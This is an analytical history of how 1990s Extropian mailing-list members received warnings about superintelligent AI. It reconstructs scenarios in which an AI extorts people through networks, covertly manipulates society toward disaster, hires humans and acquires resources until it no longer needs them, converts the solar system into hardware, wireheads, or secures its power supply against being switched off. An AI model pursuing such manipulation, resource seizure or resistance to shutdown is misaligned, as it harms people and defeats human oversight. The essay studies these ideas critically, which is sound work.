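# How the Extropians received warnings about dangerous superhuman AI

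## Who were the Extropians, and what did they mean by dynamic optimism?

The Extropians were a transhumanist movement that grew up in California at the end of the 1980s. Transhumanists think that people can and should use technology to go beyond the limits of human biology, including ageing and death. Max More, the movement's founder, studied philosophy, politics and economics at Oxford and then took a doctorate in philosophy at the University of Southern California. According to Ben Goertzel's *The Extropian Creed* (2000), More and a friend who wrote as T. O. Morrow published fifty copies of a magazine called *Extropy* in the late summer of 1988. The magazine led to an email discussion list in 1991 and a first conference in 1994. Reboil's *Extropy*, an online index of the magazine's seventeen issues, lists the launch of the Extropy Institute, which More headed, under issue 9.

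The Extropians' mailing list mattered more than their conferences. *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0*, a history from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, says that most people who considered themselves Extropians had never met another one and took part only online. The list also preserved their arguments about AI, but only from mid-1996. In *Re: is there an archive for the extropians?*, More (1996) told a member that nobody had kept an archive of the first five years.

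Nearly all the members were radical libertarians. Goertzel, who knew one leading member well and disagreed with the movement's politics, wrote that the vast majority wanted to abolish government entirely or almost entirely, and suggested "libertarian transhumanism" as a fair label for the movement. The culture was very upbeat. The Observer (1995) described Extropian T-shirts, a special handshake, a greeting ("Upward and Outward!") and cheerful new surnames. Max More, for example, was born Max O'Connor.

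### The Principles of July 1996

On 25 July 1996, when the list had just moved to a new server with a public archive, More posted the movement's creed for the benefit of newer subscribers. In this text, version 2.6, More (1996), in *The Extropian Principles*, defined extropy as a measure of intelligence, information, energy, vitality, experience, diversity, opportunity and growth, and Extropianism as the philosophy that seeks to increase it. Five principles followed:

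1. Boundless Expansion: more intelligence, an unlimited lifespan, the removal of political, cultural and biological limits, and growth into space.
2. Self-Transformation: continual moral, intellectual and physical self-improvement. More counted "uploading" among the long-term possibilities, meaning the copying of a person's mind into a computer so that the person continues there.
3. Dynamic Optimism: "Fueling dynamic action with positive expectations."
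4. Intelligent Technology: the use of science to transcend "natural" limits.
5. Spontaneous Order: decentralised, voluntary coordination, with the free market as the model, in preference to central planning.

Members had a mnemonic for the five, "Best do it so!", which *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ* spells out.

More described the third principle, which he renamed Practical Optimism in 1998, as "a rational, action-based optimism, shunning both blind faith and stagnant pessimism". His examples of pessimism were gloom, defeatism, whining about what nobody can avoid, and a negativism he thought was ingrained in the culture. He wrote that problems are "to be acknowledged but not allowed to dominate our thinking and our direction".

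More was just as critical of faith, which he also called the Pollyanna or Dr. Pangloss variety of optimism. He described people of faith as doing nothing because they are confident that some external force will solve our problems and deliver progress as a gift. His examples of external forces were God, the State and extraterrestrials. He did not mention machines, but his description also fits anyone who expects a benevolent superhuman AI to solve the world's problems without human effort.

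### The essay behind the principle

The creed gives only a short form of dynamic optimism. In November 1996 a member asked the list what the term meant and whether there could be too much of it. More (1996), in *Re: Extropian Optimism*, replied that the member should first read the essay on the subject in *Extropy* no. 8. Reboil's index also lists it there. The essay's date is less clear. More (1997), in *PHIL/PSYCH: New Dynamic Optimism essay*, gave the year as 1990 and the issue as no. 6, but the index lists no such essay in that issue. A citation in *Re: Wanted: Extropia Article* (1998) dates no. 8 to winter 1991–92. Perhaps More wrote the essay in 1990 and published it later.

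There are two versions of More's essay on dynamic optimism. More (1998), *Dynamický optimismus*, a Czech translation by Pavel Šuchmann, seems to follow the original. It lists eight aspects of optimism. More thought the first four were common to every kind of optimism and the last four (self-improvement, experiment, self-confidence, personal responsibility) were specific to the dynamic kind. In 1996 he rewrote the essay for a wider audience, with twelve characteristics, and he put it on the Institute's website in May 1997. That September, Dan Fabulich (1997), in *Re: Help! Leisure or Extro-Holocaust?*, reposted the new version to the list in full, in reply to a member who feared that accelerating change was leaving her behind. He told her it was what made extropy great.

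Someone who invokes this principle against a warning could mean at least three things: that things will go well (a forecast), that being hopeful helps people act (an attitude), or that members should not dwell on bad prospects in public (a rule about talk). A warning about AI contradicts the forecast but need not conflict with the attitude. Whether it breaks the rule depends on exactly what the rule forbids.

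In the 1996 Principles, More projected continuing progress from accelerating science, rising living standards and evolving moral practices, and he foresaw potent remedies for many ancient ailments. But he said this required people to take charge and create that future. He was more careful still in the 1997 essay, where he wrote that expecting life to get better is a purely factual belief, either right or wrong, and that an optimist claims something beyond it. He did think the facts usually favour the optimist, because the nature of the world means that "to be realistic we must normally be optimistic". Since "normally" allows exceptions, an Extropian could accept all of this and still judge that superhuman AI was one.

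In practice, expecting great technological change and approving of it probably went together. In a post called *Defining Transhumanism*, Robin Hanson, an economist on the list, suggested that most people who think about the future may engage in wishful thinking, so that those who would welcome such change are the ones willing to believe it will come. He also thought optimists tend to be more vocal.

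More's wording best supports reading dynamic optimism as an attitude. In 1997 he formally defined it as "an active, empowering, constructive attitude that creates conditions for success", which works by directing a person's focus and action towards possibilities and opportunities. In the earlier version he had called optimism and pessimism psycho-epistemological traits, a term he borrowed from the novelist Ayn Rand. He meant that they are commitments to a way of thinking and acting, beyond any estimate of the odds. Members seem to have taken it this way. Ira Brodsky (1996), in *Re: Extropian Optimism*, grouped dynamic optimism with the self-help author Dale Carnegie and est, a course of self-improvement seminars, and said that most of all it was common sense.

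More also cited evidence from the psychologist Martin Seligman that optimism helps people succeed. Seligman had tested job applicants at the insurer Met Life for optimism. A group of 129 applicants who had failed the company's usual screening but scored high on optimism outsold the pessimists in the regular sales force by 21 per cent in their first year and 57 per cent in their second. Seligman found similar patterns among students, West Point cadets and baseball teams.

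These studies all concern people who get many attempts and survive their failures. A salesman who loses a sale can call someone else. More passes on the advice of Thomas Watson of IBM that the way to succeed is to double one's failure rate. That may be excellent advice for selling insurance, but it assumes that no single failure is final, and the people who warned about superhuman AI were worried about a failure that would be. More's evidence doesn't cover that case. He did leave room to treat it differently, since he asked for "calculated risks" and said that attending to the good side of things must never mean ignoring warning signals.

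More's rule about talk restricted complaints but allowed constructive warnings. Under the heading "Refraining from Complaining", he wrote that when an optimist thinks of a negative event, she keeps it to herself or "speaks of it only to help others or to seek ...". In the 1996 Principles he added a duty to spread optimism by word and example. He also wanted critics around, and wrote that an optimist who hears only agreement ends up with a distorted view of the world.

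Two kinds of warning still fit More's rule badly. One is the warning that superhuman machines are coming and will kill us, and that nobody can do anything about it. Read strictly, the rule would require anyone who believes this to stay silent. That seems a mistake, because a person can't know that a problem has no solution before others have had a chance to look at it.

Some warnings called for AI development to stop or slow down. Dynamic optimism did not forbid this, and More himself favoured "careful and cautious development of powerful technologies". But other Extropian principles made such proposals hard to accept. More wanted Extropians to maintain the pace of progress and refused to "stifle evolutionary advancement". Under the principle of Spontaneous Order, he also rejected control by experts and had little trust in political solutions. Even an optimist who proposed holding AI back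 had to answer these objections.

The Extropians also held predictions of environmental and resource disaster in contempt. In the Principles, More attacked an "apocalyptic environmentalism which hallucinates catastrophe" and issues irresponsible doomsday predictions, and in the original essay he had classed ecological visions of doomsday with the pessimist's belief in a malevolent universe. *Extropy* reviewed the books of Julian Simon, an economist who argued that human ingenuity overcomes shortages, under the title "Economist Against the Apocalyptics", and later printed Simon himself on scares about population and resources. Readers were therefore used to dismissing predictions of disaster. Simon's case rested on a long record of shortages that people had feared and then overcome. Superhuman AI had no such record in either direction, so the same dismissal wasn't justified there, though it's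 easy to see why it might have felt justified.

### The words, and the ideas members already had

A few terms recur in the list's arguments. Superintelligence, which members shortened to SI, means a mind that greatly outperforms the best human minds in practically every field. They wrote ">AI" for any AI of greater than human intelligence, even one only slightly smarter than a person. "Power" comes from the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge, who used it in *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992) for beings far beyond human intelligence. In that book, human researchers wake a malevolent Power in an ancient archive, so the word was already associated with danger.

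"Singularity" had more than one meaning. On the list it usually meant the point at which minds smarter than human ones begin to drive change, after which prediction becomes hard. Goertzel used it for the moment when artificial intelligence first exceeds human intelligence. In the 1996 Principles, More defined it without mentioning AI, as a time when things will be so different, and changing so fast, that nobody can accurately foresee life beyond it. He added that only some Extropians expected one.

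That definition is hard to reconcile with the forecast of progress a couple of sentences earlier. If nobody can see past the Singularity, nobody can project rising living standards past it either. An optimist about life after the Singularity is left with only the attitude, and the hope that acting well beforehand makes some difference.

The basic ideas about dangerous machines were already familiar to people with this background. The statistician I. J. Good had set out the central argument in 1965, in "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine". A machine that far surpassed any human at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. It could therefore design a better machine, which could design a better one again, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. List members discussed the same process as self-augmentation,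 meaning a machine's use of its intelligence to increase that intelligence. Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control, but he gave no reason to expect that it would be docile.

In "The Coming Technological Singularity", a paper he gave at a NASA-sponsored symposium in 1993, Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly after. He doubted that people could confine such a mind, since one that thought much faster than its keepers would find a way to talk itself out. He also doubted that they could prevent its creation, because the competitive advantage was so great that any country that held back would expect another to go ahead. He thought the result could be pretty bad, and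 named the physical extinction of the human race as one possibility.

The roboticist Hans Moravec considered much the same prospect and was untroubled. In *Mind Children* (1988) he described intelligent robots as humanity's descendants, who would inherit the future. The Extropians knew him well. More reviewed the book in the second issue of *Extropy*, under his old name, and put it among the first ten titles on the reading list in the 1996 Principles. Moravec wrote for issues 9 and 10. Goertzel quotes him telling the writer Mark Dery in 1993 that it doesn't matter what people do, because the future will leave them behind like the second stage of a rocket, and that what counts in the long run is "what's left over". Goertzel thought Moravec was playing devil's advocate. He also found the remark hard to reconcile with the views of More, whose ideal posthuman was to "exude benevolence", and he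 called this contradiction the movement's core weakness and a primary source of its energy.

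## What did the earliest surviving warnings say?

The earliest surviving warnings are probably not the first that members gave, because the public archive lacks the list's first five years. In June 1999 a member named Harvey Newstrom, quoted in *Re: Nextropians* (Yudkowsky, 1999), gave part of the reason. He said the early list had been open only to paying members, and its rules forbade copying posts to anyone else. Eliezer Yudkowsky, then nineteen and later one of the best-known writers on the dangers of AI, compared the loss to the burning of the Library of Alexandria.

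More told him to relax. He said he had practically everything since the list began "in 1991 or 1992", and he believed that at least a couple of other people did too. This seems to conflict with his 1996 statement that nobody had kept an archive. Perhaps he meant that there was no organised archive he could open to members, and wasn't counting his own old mail. Nobody seems to have published the early posts, so a date in the public archive shows that an idea had reached the list by then, but not who had it first.

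### Traces from before the archive

*Extropy* magazine is a better record of those years. Deku-shrub, a contributor to the LessWrong forum, reports having pieced together most of the issues from 1988 to 1996. One essay in the magazine, *Pigs in Cyberspace* (Moravec, 1992), comes close to the later warnings. Moravec predicted that intelligent machines would spread through space and gradually turn it into computing hardware, because success would depend on using matter in ever more refined ways. A copied human mind would do badly there, since it would have to use computing power to simulate a body, which its competitors did without. To save computing power, it would replace one part of itself after another until nobody could call the result human. Moravec expected the superminds of that age to be as remote from human concerns as people are from those of bacteria.

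Moravec published the essay in *Extropy* in March 1993, so the magazine's readers had this picture more than three years before the archive begins. He didn't offer it as a warning, and even added the consolation that a supermind might occasionally remember the human past in such detail that the remembered people would be alive again.

The other trace is Dan Clemmensen's first paper on the Singularity, dated 20 April 1996, three months before the archive begins. Clemmensen, who had been one of the list's most persistent writers on AI in 1996, mentioned on a later mailing list in January 2002 that he had lost the paper. The Australian writer Damien Broderick had kept a copy and posted it in full in *Paths to the Singularity* (Broderick, 2002).

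In April, Clemmensen wrote that the being that emerges from the Singularity, which he called S, could end all human life and destroy the earth. He advised readers not to concern themselves with this, because S would do so only after due consideration and because S's creation was inevitable. He thought people might be able to address earlier dangers, such as frightened people shutting down the computer networks, or workers no longer turning up once they realised that machines had made their jobs pointless. By September he was asking the list how to prevent the disaster he had told readers not to worry about.

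### Voss and More on what the machines would value

The warnings in the archive begin in late August 1996, in two connected threads called "Thinking about the future..." and "Controlling AI". A post by David Musick on 25 August prompted the first of them, though he didn't mean it as a warning. Musick thought it was only a matter of time before AI far exceeded human abilities. He saw no reason to think people would stay in control past a certain point, and doubted that current forms of life would have much of a chance. He added that this didn't disturb him much and was probably a good thing.

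Peter Voss, who later founded several AI companies, replied the same day. In *Controlling AI*, Voss (1996) accepted the forecast but didn't welcome it. Asked, in effect, to accept his own replacement, he wrote "I'll die trying!" He thought that before AI outsmarted them, people needed major breakthroughs in philosophy, ethics and psychology to work out what their lives were for, how they arrived at their values and how to motivate themselves to act on them. Then they would have a chance of building AI that shared their purposes. He didn't want AI design left to random or evolutionary processes. He also suggested developing AI first as an extension of human minds, before it became too autonomous.

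Voss's warning assumes only that AI will become more capable than people and that its behaviour will depend on the goals it ends up with. The machine doesn't have to be hostile, improve quickly or be the only one. But his proposed response was very demanding, because he wanted an answer to the purpose of life, which philosophers had debated for well over two thousand years, before a deadline that nobody knew.

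Anders Sandberg, a Swedish student who became one of the list's most prolific members, replied on 26 August that he thought it very hard to give an AI preassigned goals, because one that is flexible enough, or that evolves, will probably change them (Sandberg 1996, *Re: Controlling AI*). He meant this as a problem with Voss's plan, but it also adds to Voss's worry, because an AI could start out sharing human purposes and lose them later.

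Sandberg (1996), in *Re: Thinking about the future...*, was more hopeful about how people and machines would live together, suggesting that they would occupy different niches. Earth would be a hostile place for a tiny machine built for space, because the air would corrode it and gravity would make leaving difficult. Such machines could gather materials more easily in the asteroid belt and trade with people from there.

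More replied a few hours later, one month after he had posted the Extropian Principles. He agreed about the niches and pointed to a dangerous period before the separation. He thought it possible, even likely, that superintelligence would arrive before really good robots. The first SIs would then live in the computer networks that people already used for crucial functions. People would still have a strong position if the SIs needed them to do physical work, but SIs in the networks "could exert massive extortionary power, if they were so inclined". He concluded that SI researchers should pay attention to the values and motivations they built into SIs.

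More gave one of the first warnings in the archive. He named a problem together with something to do about it, as his own principle of dynamic optimism allowed. Hanson answered within two hours that More credited values with too much and social institutions with too little.

More's warning is limited because an extortionist wants something from the victim, so the threat lasts only as long as the machines have a use for people. The next day Sandberg objected that any superintelligence could work out that humans react irrationally to extortion. That is a fair point about open threats, which people often resist even when doing so harms them greatly. But his objection doesn't apply if the machine never has to make a threat or no longer wants anything from people.

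### Clemmensen's side-effect argument

Clemmensen took up the case of a machine that had no more use for people. A member, apparently Nadia Reed Raven St Crow, had asked what needs an AI could have and what it would want to destroy us *for*. On 30 August Clemmensen (1996), in *Re: Thinking about the future...*, replied with an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. If people can produce one SI, they can probably produce many. The one that matters is an SI whose motivation is to become more intelligent, because its progress feeds on itself.
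2. The first SI is very likely to have this motivation. Its creators presumably want more intelligence, or they wouldn't have built it. It may also be a collaboration between a computer and a person, in which case it includes someone with that motivation.
3. At first the SI needs people to get it more computing power. It can hire them by letter or telephone, as people hire each other, and it will have no difficulty arranging credit card numbers and bank accounts. Within a few days or weeks it can design the automated tools it needs and have them built.
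4. Once it has those tools it no longer needs human services, so usefulness is no longer a reason for it to preserve humanity.
5. It continues to pursue intelligence. It might gather all the mass in the solar system, most of which is in the sun, and convert it into computing hardware. It might then compress this into a neutron star to make it faster still. Humanity dies as "a trivial side effect".

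The neutron star came from Clemmensen's April paper, which explained that denser hardware shortens the distance signals have to travel. He estimated that a computer with the mass of the sun would run six to nine orders of magnitude faster as neutron matter than as atoms. He had used this in April as an example of how unpredictable S would be, but in August it illustrated how people could die without anybody wishing them harm.

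Step 2 is the weakest as he first put it, because people who want more intelligence might build a machine that helps them get it without itself wanting any. The next day, Clemmensen (1996) gave a better reason in *The SI That Ate Chicago*. He argued that a more intelligent SI can achieve most goals more readily, so increasing its intelligence is likely to be an intermediate goal whatever its other goals are. This reason doesn't depend on the creators' motives, and it makes the side-effect argument much stronger. It is an early statement of what writers on AI now call instrumental convergence.

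That post was a reply to another member, Eric Watt Forste, who had attacked step 4. Forste argued that humanity is a large store of computing power. Just as people look things up on the Web before working them out from scratch, an SI would solve more problems by cooperating with human researchers than by eating them. Clemmensen agreed that this would hold early on, but he thought an SI would soon be able to work out knowledge faster than it could get it from a person. It could also offer to host the upload of anyone who wished, and once enough people had accepted, the knowledge left only in what he called "meat" humans would stop being attractive. Clemmensen's argument is stronger. If the machine keeps improving and people don't, the value of asking them falls towards nothing, and Forste's reason for keeping them no longer holds.

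It's less clear that the machine would need a strong reason to keep people. The earth has about three millionths of the mass of the sun and receives less than a billionth of its light. An SI that used everything else could leave people their planet and supply the light itself with a tiny share of its resources. So the argument holds only if the SI gives human survival no weight, or too little to justify giving up even that share. Clemmensen seems to have seen this condition. On 3 September he wrote that an AI was likely to destroy humanity as a side effect "unless the AI has the active preservation of humanity as a goal". He hoped that an SI would develop a "morality" that included preserving people or, better, uplifting them all, and he was still trying to figure out how transhumanists could further that.

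Hanson also doubted the neutron star, asking on 22 September why an SI would care so little about distant returns that it would pack all its matter into one fast computer and send no probes elsewhere. This is a good objection to that ending, but an SI that cared about distant returns might send probes to other stars and could still want the nearby matter.

The argument convinced at least one member who rejected the more familiar story of hostile machines. On 4 September Raven St Crow (1996), in *Re: Thinking about the future...*, still couldn't see what would make an artificial intelligence malicious, except perhaps a programmer who built malice in or people who attacked it first. But she could easily see one destroying people inadvertently by making changes to the ecosystem that were rational from its own point of view, "Like we pave over the forest to build our city." Her example is better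 than the neutron star because it needs no exotic physics and people have done it many times.

On 31 August Clemmensen predicted that better software tools and visual displays would lead to the Singularity within ten years, but no superintelligence had appeared by the end of 2006. That error doesn't affect the argument, which concerns what happens after an SI exists, but it is a reason to be wary of his other confident numbers, including the days or weeks in step 3.

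### Bostrom on unnoticed manipulation

Nick Bostrom's warning of 3 September 1996 was a reply to Hanson, who had said that the police would hunt down an AI that misbehaved. In *Re: Thinking about the future...*, Bostrom (1996) assumed the worst about the AI's motives, that it was malicious, and asked whether society could cope. Bostrom, then at the London School of Economics and signing himself Nicholas, later wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), which brought these arguments to a wide public.

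Bostrom thought a moderate >AI, one that exceeded even a very brilliant human, would be manageable. If it misbehaved in a laboratory, its keepers would switch it off. If it ran a banking system, it could cause great losses, but hardly total destruction unless somebody had given it unrestricted power over nuclear weapons or something similar. However, he said transhumanists usually had in mind a machine perhaps a million times faster than a human brain, with memory to match. He suggested that such a machine might manipulate society through proposals that all seemed very reasonable, shifting attitudes and policies without anyone noticing while it appeared perfectly decent and concerned for human welfare.

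Bostrom saw that whether this could work depends on what there is to know about people. He described society as quasi-chaotic, so that a small disturbance often has large and unexpected consequences later. This lets a manipulator get a big effect from a small push, but it also makes the effect hard to predict. A machine could aim its pushes only if society also contained regularities that were obvious to it but looked like irrelevant coincidences to people. He didn't claim to know how much more psychology and sociology such a machine could learn in a few years than people know now.

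Chaos may be less of an obstacle than this suggests. The machine could make a small change, see what happens and adjust, rather than foresee the whole course of events from one initial push. This requires only that it can reliably predict how people will react in the short term, which is a weaker assumption than Bostrom's hidden laws of society. But even if it thought a million times faster than people, it would still have to wait for elections, quarrels and changes of fashion to run their course before it could adjust.

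Bostrom also thought the amount of manipulation required would depend on how close humanity already was to "the nearest road to disaster". He suggested that it might be close, giving as examples a deadly virus made as a by-product of a medical experiment and a small incident that led to escalating hatred between China and the United States. A malicious machine might only have to help along a disaster that people could already cause themselves. He concluded that a single full-blown and malicious >AI would more likely than not be able to annihilate humanity "within decades", even if society was initially determined to take precautions.

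Clemmensen replied five hours later that it would take "weeks, not decades". They disagreed because they had different methods in mind. Bostrom's machine works through people and at their pace, while Clemmensen's augments itself and needs people only for the first orders of equipment. In the April paper, he had estimated that an intelligence of merely human level could direct this stage in a few days to three weeks, and that a smarter one might need only hours. That seems far too quick for 1996, or for any economy in which people have to pour concrete and ship parts. Bostrom's estimate of decades is easier to believe, and still alarming.

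Forste (1996), in *Thinking about the future*, didn't doubt the claim about ability "at all", but he did have doubts about motive. He thought a superintelligence with enough interests and projects of its own would give people little to fear. On 4 September he asked for solid counterarguments to that view and wondered whether he was being an ostrich. Clemmensen answered with the shortest version of the side-effect argument. He could think of many goals that would be best served by as much computing capacity as possible, and a superintelligence with such a goal might convert all available resources into computers and wipe out humanity in the process.

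### Musick and the soil bacteria

By November Musick had changed his mind, at least about whether the prospect was disturbing. In *Transforming Ourselves*, a thread he started on 16 November, Musick (1996) expected that people could control intelligent machines for a while but that the machines would eventually become too smart for this. He proposed that people transform themselves to keep up. Lyle Burkhead (1996), writing in the same thread, saw no threat to begin with. He observed that Sun Microsystems, the computer company, was far more intelligent and powerful than he was and that he didn't regard it as a threat to his existence.

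On 17 November Musick conceded most of this for the near future. He thought intelligent machines would at first be a great benefit, and that even machines several times more intelligent than people would probably have no reason to harm them. His warning was about machines that could redesign themselves and had begun to develop very quickly. Eventually, he wrote, they would see human beings as "incredibly entropic and wasteful systems" that use a great deal of matter and energy to produce very little thought. Destroying people to reuse their material would trouble such machines about as much as disturbing soil bacteria to build a house troubles us. They would probably also want to turn off the sun, since it wastes far more energy than people do.

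Moravec's essay gives some idea of how large the waste could look. He estimated that a person and their immediate surroundings could be stored in about 10<sup>18</sup> bits, and that cleverly arranged matter might hold one bit per hundred atoms. A human body has roughly 7 × 10<sup>27</sup> atoms. By these figures, the atoms in one body could store about seventy million people along with their surroundings.

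Musick did not distinguish between two reasons the machines might have for destroying humans. The bacteria illustrate indifference, as in Clemmensen's argument, because the builder has nothing against them and they happen to be in the way. But Musick also wrote that destroying a human would seem "very good" to the machines, because it would end a waste of precious matter. A machine that thinks this isn't indifferent to people, because it considers their existence bad.

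Musick called the machines "hard-core Extropians" who would be constantly working to decrease entropy and increase extropy. He was partly joking, but the description raises a serious difficulty for the movement. If More's Principles called only for more extropy, Musick's machines would be following them better than the movement's human members. But More also refused in the Principles to let anyone coerce individuals for the supposed good of the whole, so this conclusion doesn't follow. An AI that learned the goal without this restriction would be an Extropian of the kind Musick feared.

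The comparison with bacteria has a weakness, because soil bacteria are doing very well. Builders destroy some colonies but leave nearly all the rest, because they want only a little of the soil. People would be in real danger only if the machines wanted nearly everything, including the sun. On 19 November, Musick (1996) gave some support for that possibility in *Transforming Ourselves*. He argued that life has converted more and more of the earth's matter into itself since it began, and that older forms become less able to maintain themselves among newer ones. The trend is real, but a great many old forms have survived it, including bacteria, which are among the oldest.

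Musick apologised for sounding like a doomsayer and ended his post with a request: "Someone please convince me that my reasoning is incorrect." He sent the same text to the list again the next day. One member, Max M (1996), replied in *Re: Transforming Ourselves* that he didn't buy the claim about waste. Forste suggested that advanced beings might use people to process certain kinds of information, as people use calculators. On 22 November Musick replied that this would be much more likely if people had better interfaces, such as computers linked directly to their brains. Clemmensen's August answer to a similar suggestion from Forste applies here too, since people would be worth keeping for this purpose only until something else could do the same processing with fewer resources.

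### Which premises each warning needs

The warnings differ in what has to be true before people come to harm.

| Date (1996) | Author | How the harm comes about | Motive | Fast self-improvement? | A single machine? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 August | Voss | AI with other purposes outsmarts people | Goals that differ from ours | No | No |
| 26 August | More | SIs in the networks extort people | No regard for our interests, and a wish for something from us | No, but SI must come before good robots | No |
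| 30 August to 4 September | Clemmensen | An SI takes the matter people depend on | Indifference | Yes, over days or weeks | In effect, since one matters |
| 3 September | Bostrom | Unnoticed manipulation towards disaster | Malice | No, but it must think far faster than people | Yes |
| 17 November | Musick | Machines reuse the matter and energy of people | Indifference, or dislike of waste | Yes, once machines can redesign themselves | No |

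Only Bostrom's warning depends on a malicious machine, and he assumed the malice to test Hanson's confidence in the police. Asking why a machine would hate people therefore responds only to his scenario. The same is true of Burkhead's remark about Sun Microsystems, because his point was that a powerful entity needn't set out to destroy anyone, which Clemmensen had already said in August.

Clemmensen's warning depends most on speed. On 10 September Sandberg complained that members seemed to imagine an SI appearing out of nowhere. As Clemmensen quoted him, he expected a succession of better and better minds, from which people would learn about the dangers, unless the growth was very fast and uncontrolled. If Sandberg was right, Clemmensen's SI would not have its head start or its few unobserved weeks. This objection weakens Musick's warning much less. Musick expected the machines to develop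 very quickly in the end, but he thought people who failed to transform themselves might have as much as one or two hundred years, and he had many machines in mind from the beginning.

That also limits how reassuring it is to have many machines instead of one. Rivals might stop Bostrom's lone malicious AI, but several machines that all want the same matter are no safer for the people using it, unless some of the machines have a reason to protect them.

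## Would a smarter mind be a kinder one?

Several members thought a superintelligence would find its own reason to protect people, or at least to leave them alone. Forste argued from the way a mind's projects compete with one another, Sandberg from evolution and upbringing, and Yudkowsky from moral truth. These arguments have little in common, so each needs its own answer.

### A mind with many projects

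In September 1996, Forste argued that a superintelligence with plenty of projects would be little threat to people. Even if its main aim at first was to destroy human civilisation, he doubted that this would stay its main aim for long. Many of its other projects would go faster with human cooperation, and they would compete with the destructive one and weaken it. He compared this to bloodlust in people, which the desires for sex, money and "power-by-consent" usually keep in check, because a taste for violence serves them badly in the long run. He expected greater intelligence to strengthen the effect, since the brightest people he knew of seemed to pursue many unrelated projects at once, and a true superintelligence might be bored with fewer.

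This is a fairly good reply to the worry about malice. It explains why a machine with one ugly wish among many might never act on it, whereas Bostrom's scenario, which Forste was answering, had assumed the malice. But the comparison with bloodlust is limited. People hold back from violence partly because they fear retaliation from the victim's friends, arrest, and the loss of future business partners. Forste partly allowed for this when he wrote that the strength of the damping depends on how routine violence is in a person's society. If much of the restraint comes from a person's surroundings, a mind that could annihilate humanity would lack that restraint. The wish might also survive the damping. A man who holds back from hitting his boss because he needs the job may still want to hit him, and may do it once he no longer needs the job.

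Forste had suggested in another post that an SI could work through the five billion people who already had sensors and limbs instead of building its own. On 4 September Clemmensen replied that the SI would need people's cooperation only for a short time, because employing them means contracts and management. As in his August argument, it would hire people only until it had its own tools, which he now expected to come from nanotechnology, the building of things with molecular machines.

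Damping does even less to prevent harm from indifference, which was Clemmensen's worry. A mind's projects damp one another only when they conflict. Acquiring more matter, energy and computing power conflicts with few projects and, as Clemmensen had pointed out, helps with most goals. A machine with many unrelated projects therefore has many reasons to acquire these resources. Forste's pluralism makes the machine less likely to destroy people as an end in itself, but perhaps more likely to destroy them as a by-product of acquiring them.

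Forste could fairly reply that a mind with a thousand projects is more likely to take some interest in people than a mind with one. Even a weak interest might be enough, since an SI would give up very little of the solar system by leaving people the earth. This seems to be the best version of his argument, and it deserves some weight. Still, a machine could be curious about people without caring about their welfare, and it might be content with a few specimens or good records.

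### Evolution and upbringing

Sandberg warned on 26 August 1996 that an AI would probably change its preassigned goals, but he didn't think the change had to be random. If there are evolutionarily stable goals, he wrote, then systems that direct their own evolution will probably move towards them too. A goal is stable in this sense if rival goals can't displace it once it is common. He added that, for this to hold, the rules of memetic evolution, by which ideas spread and change, must not differ crucially from those of the genetic evolution that produced us.

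This is reassuring only if the stable goals are also kind to people, which Sandberg did not claim. Evolution most reliably produces the goals of staying alive, gathering resources and leaving descendants. Moravec had already applied that pattern to machines in *Pigs in Cyberspace*, and the result had no room for anything recognisably human. Evolution has also produced cooperation and tenderness, but mostly towards relatives and partners who can return the favour. Machines could well drift towards sharing the goals that Clemmensen feared.

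The next day Sandberg agreed with More that the values of SIs mattered, but thought those values might be hard to code. He liked an idea from David Brin's science fiction stories, such as "Lungfish", that people could raise an AI a bit like a child so that it acquired human values. He thought an AI living in the Net might well identify with the struggles against censorship, which would limit it, and against Microsoft, whose products might not suit its distributed mind.

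Raising an AI like a child has a practical appeal, because nobody knew how to write human values down, whereas people raise children all the time. But children are born inclined to want approval, copy the people around them, and be upset by other people's distress. A kitten in the same household learns where the food is, but it doesn't take on the family's morals. Designers would have to give an AI some equivalent of the child's inborn traits, so part of the coding problem remains. That part may be easier than writing out a whole system of values, though Sandberg didn't say how anyone would do it.

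But in his own example, the AI in the Net opposes censorship because censorship would limit it, and there's no sign that anyone raised it to hold this value. The members of the list also oppose censorship, so the AI would be their ally, though only while its interests agreed with theirs.

Clemmensen expected the first SI to be a collaboration between a person and a computer. If his morality went into it, he wrote, it would try to preserve those people who wished to remain human, though he admitted that he couldn't justify this by any utilitarian argument. He also hoped that the SI's intelligence and knowledge would lead to "its discovery of a compelling reason to be nice to humanity".

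The first hope at least involves a mechanism, though it depends on who the human partner is and whether that partner's values still count after the computer half has grown enormously. The second is harder to understand because it's unclear why an SI would find the reason compelling. If the reason has to appeal to something the SI already wants, Clemmensen's own claim that people would soon have nothing to offer it counts against him. If the reason would move any mind that understood it, whatever that mind wanted before, then morality must have an unusual power over minds. Clemmensen left this as a hope, but two years later Yudkowsky relied on something very like it.

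### Why a machine might skip its task

Forste's idea that a superintelligence would tire of a single project assumes that it can get bored. Bostrom distrusted such inferences from human psychology and gave his reasons in *Superintelligences' motivation* (1997), which he posted to the list on 29 January.

He asked members to imagine a superintelligence that understands its own workings about as well as a superb future neuroscientist might understand a brain, and that can alter itself at will, perhaps with a robot arm or by rewriting its own program. He called such a system "autopotent". He thought superintelligences would tend to become autopotent, because they would easily come to understand themselves and might gain power over themselves with people's permission or through cunning.

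Suppose the designers motivate this machine with pleasure and pain. They set it a difficult physics problem, and it works on the problem because it expects a reward for solving it. But if it ultimately wants the experience of the reward, it can get that much faster by switching the pleasure on directly. It can even put itself into the state it would have been in after solving the problem, make the pleasure as strong as possible, and keep it going indefinitely. It then has no reason to care about the physics. Writers on AI now call this behaviour wireheading.

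Bostrom's solution was to give the machine an ultimate goal outside itself. If the goal is to solve the physics problem, neither pleasure nor a false belief that it has succeeded will achieve it. The machine can foresee this, so it doesn't tamper with itself. Pleasure and pain could still play some part, for instance if the external values included a rule against directly stimulating one's own pleasure centre.

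The argument is sound only if its "if" condition holds. A machine trained with rewards might come to want the reward, solved problems, or something else that usually accompanied the reward. Bostrom's solution also requires designers to make the machine care about the problem itself rather than its internal record of having solved it. This is hard because the machine learns about the world only through its own internal states, and he didn't explain how designers could do it.

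Clemmensen's point about intermediate goals also applies to a machine absorbed in its own pleasure. If it wants the pleasure to last, it has a reason to secure its power supply and stop anyone who might switch it off.

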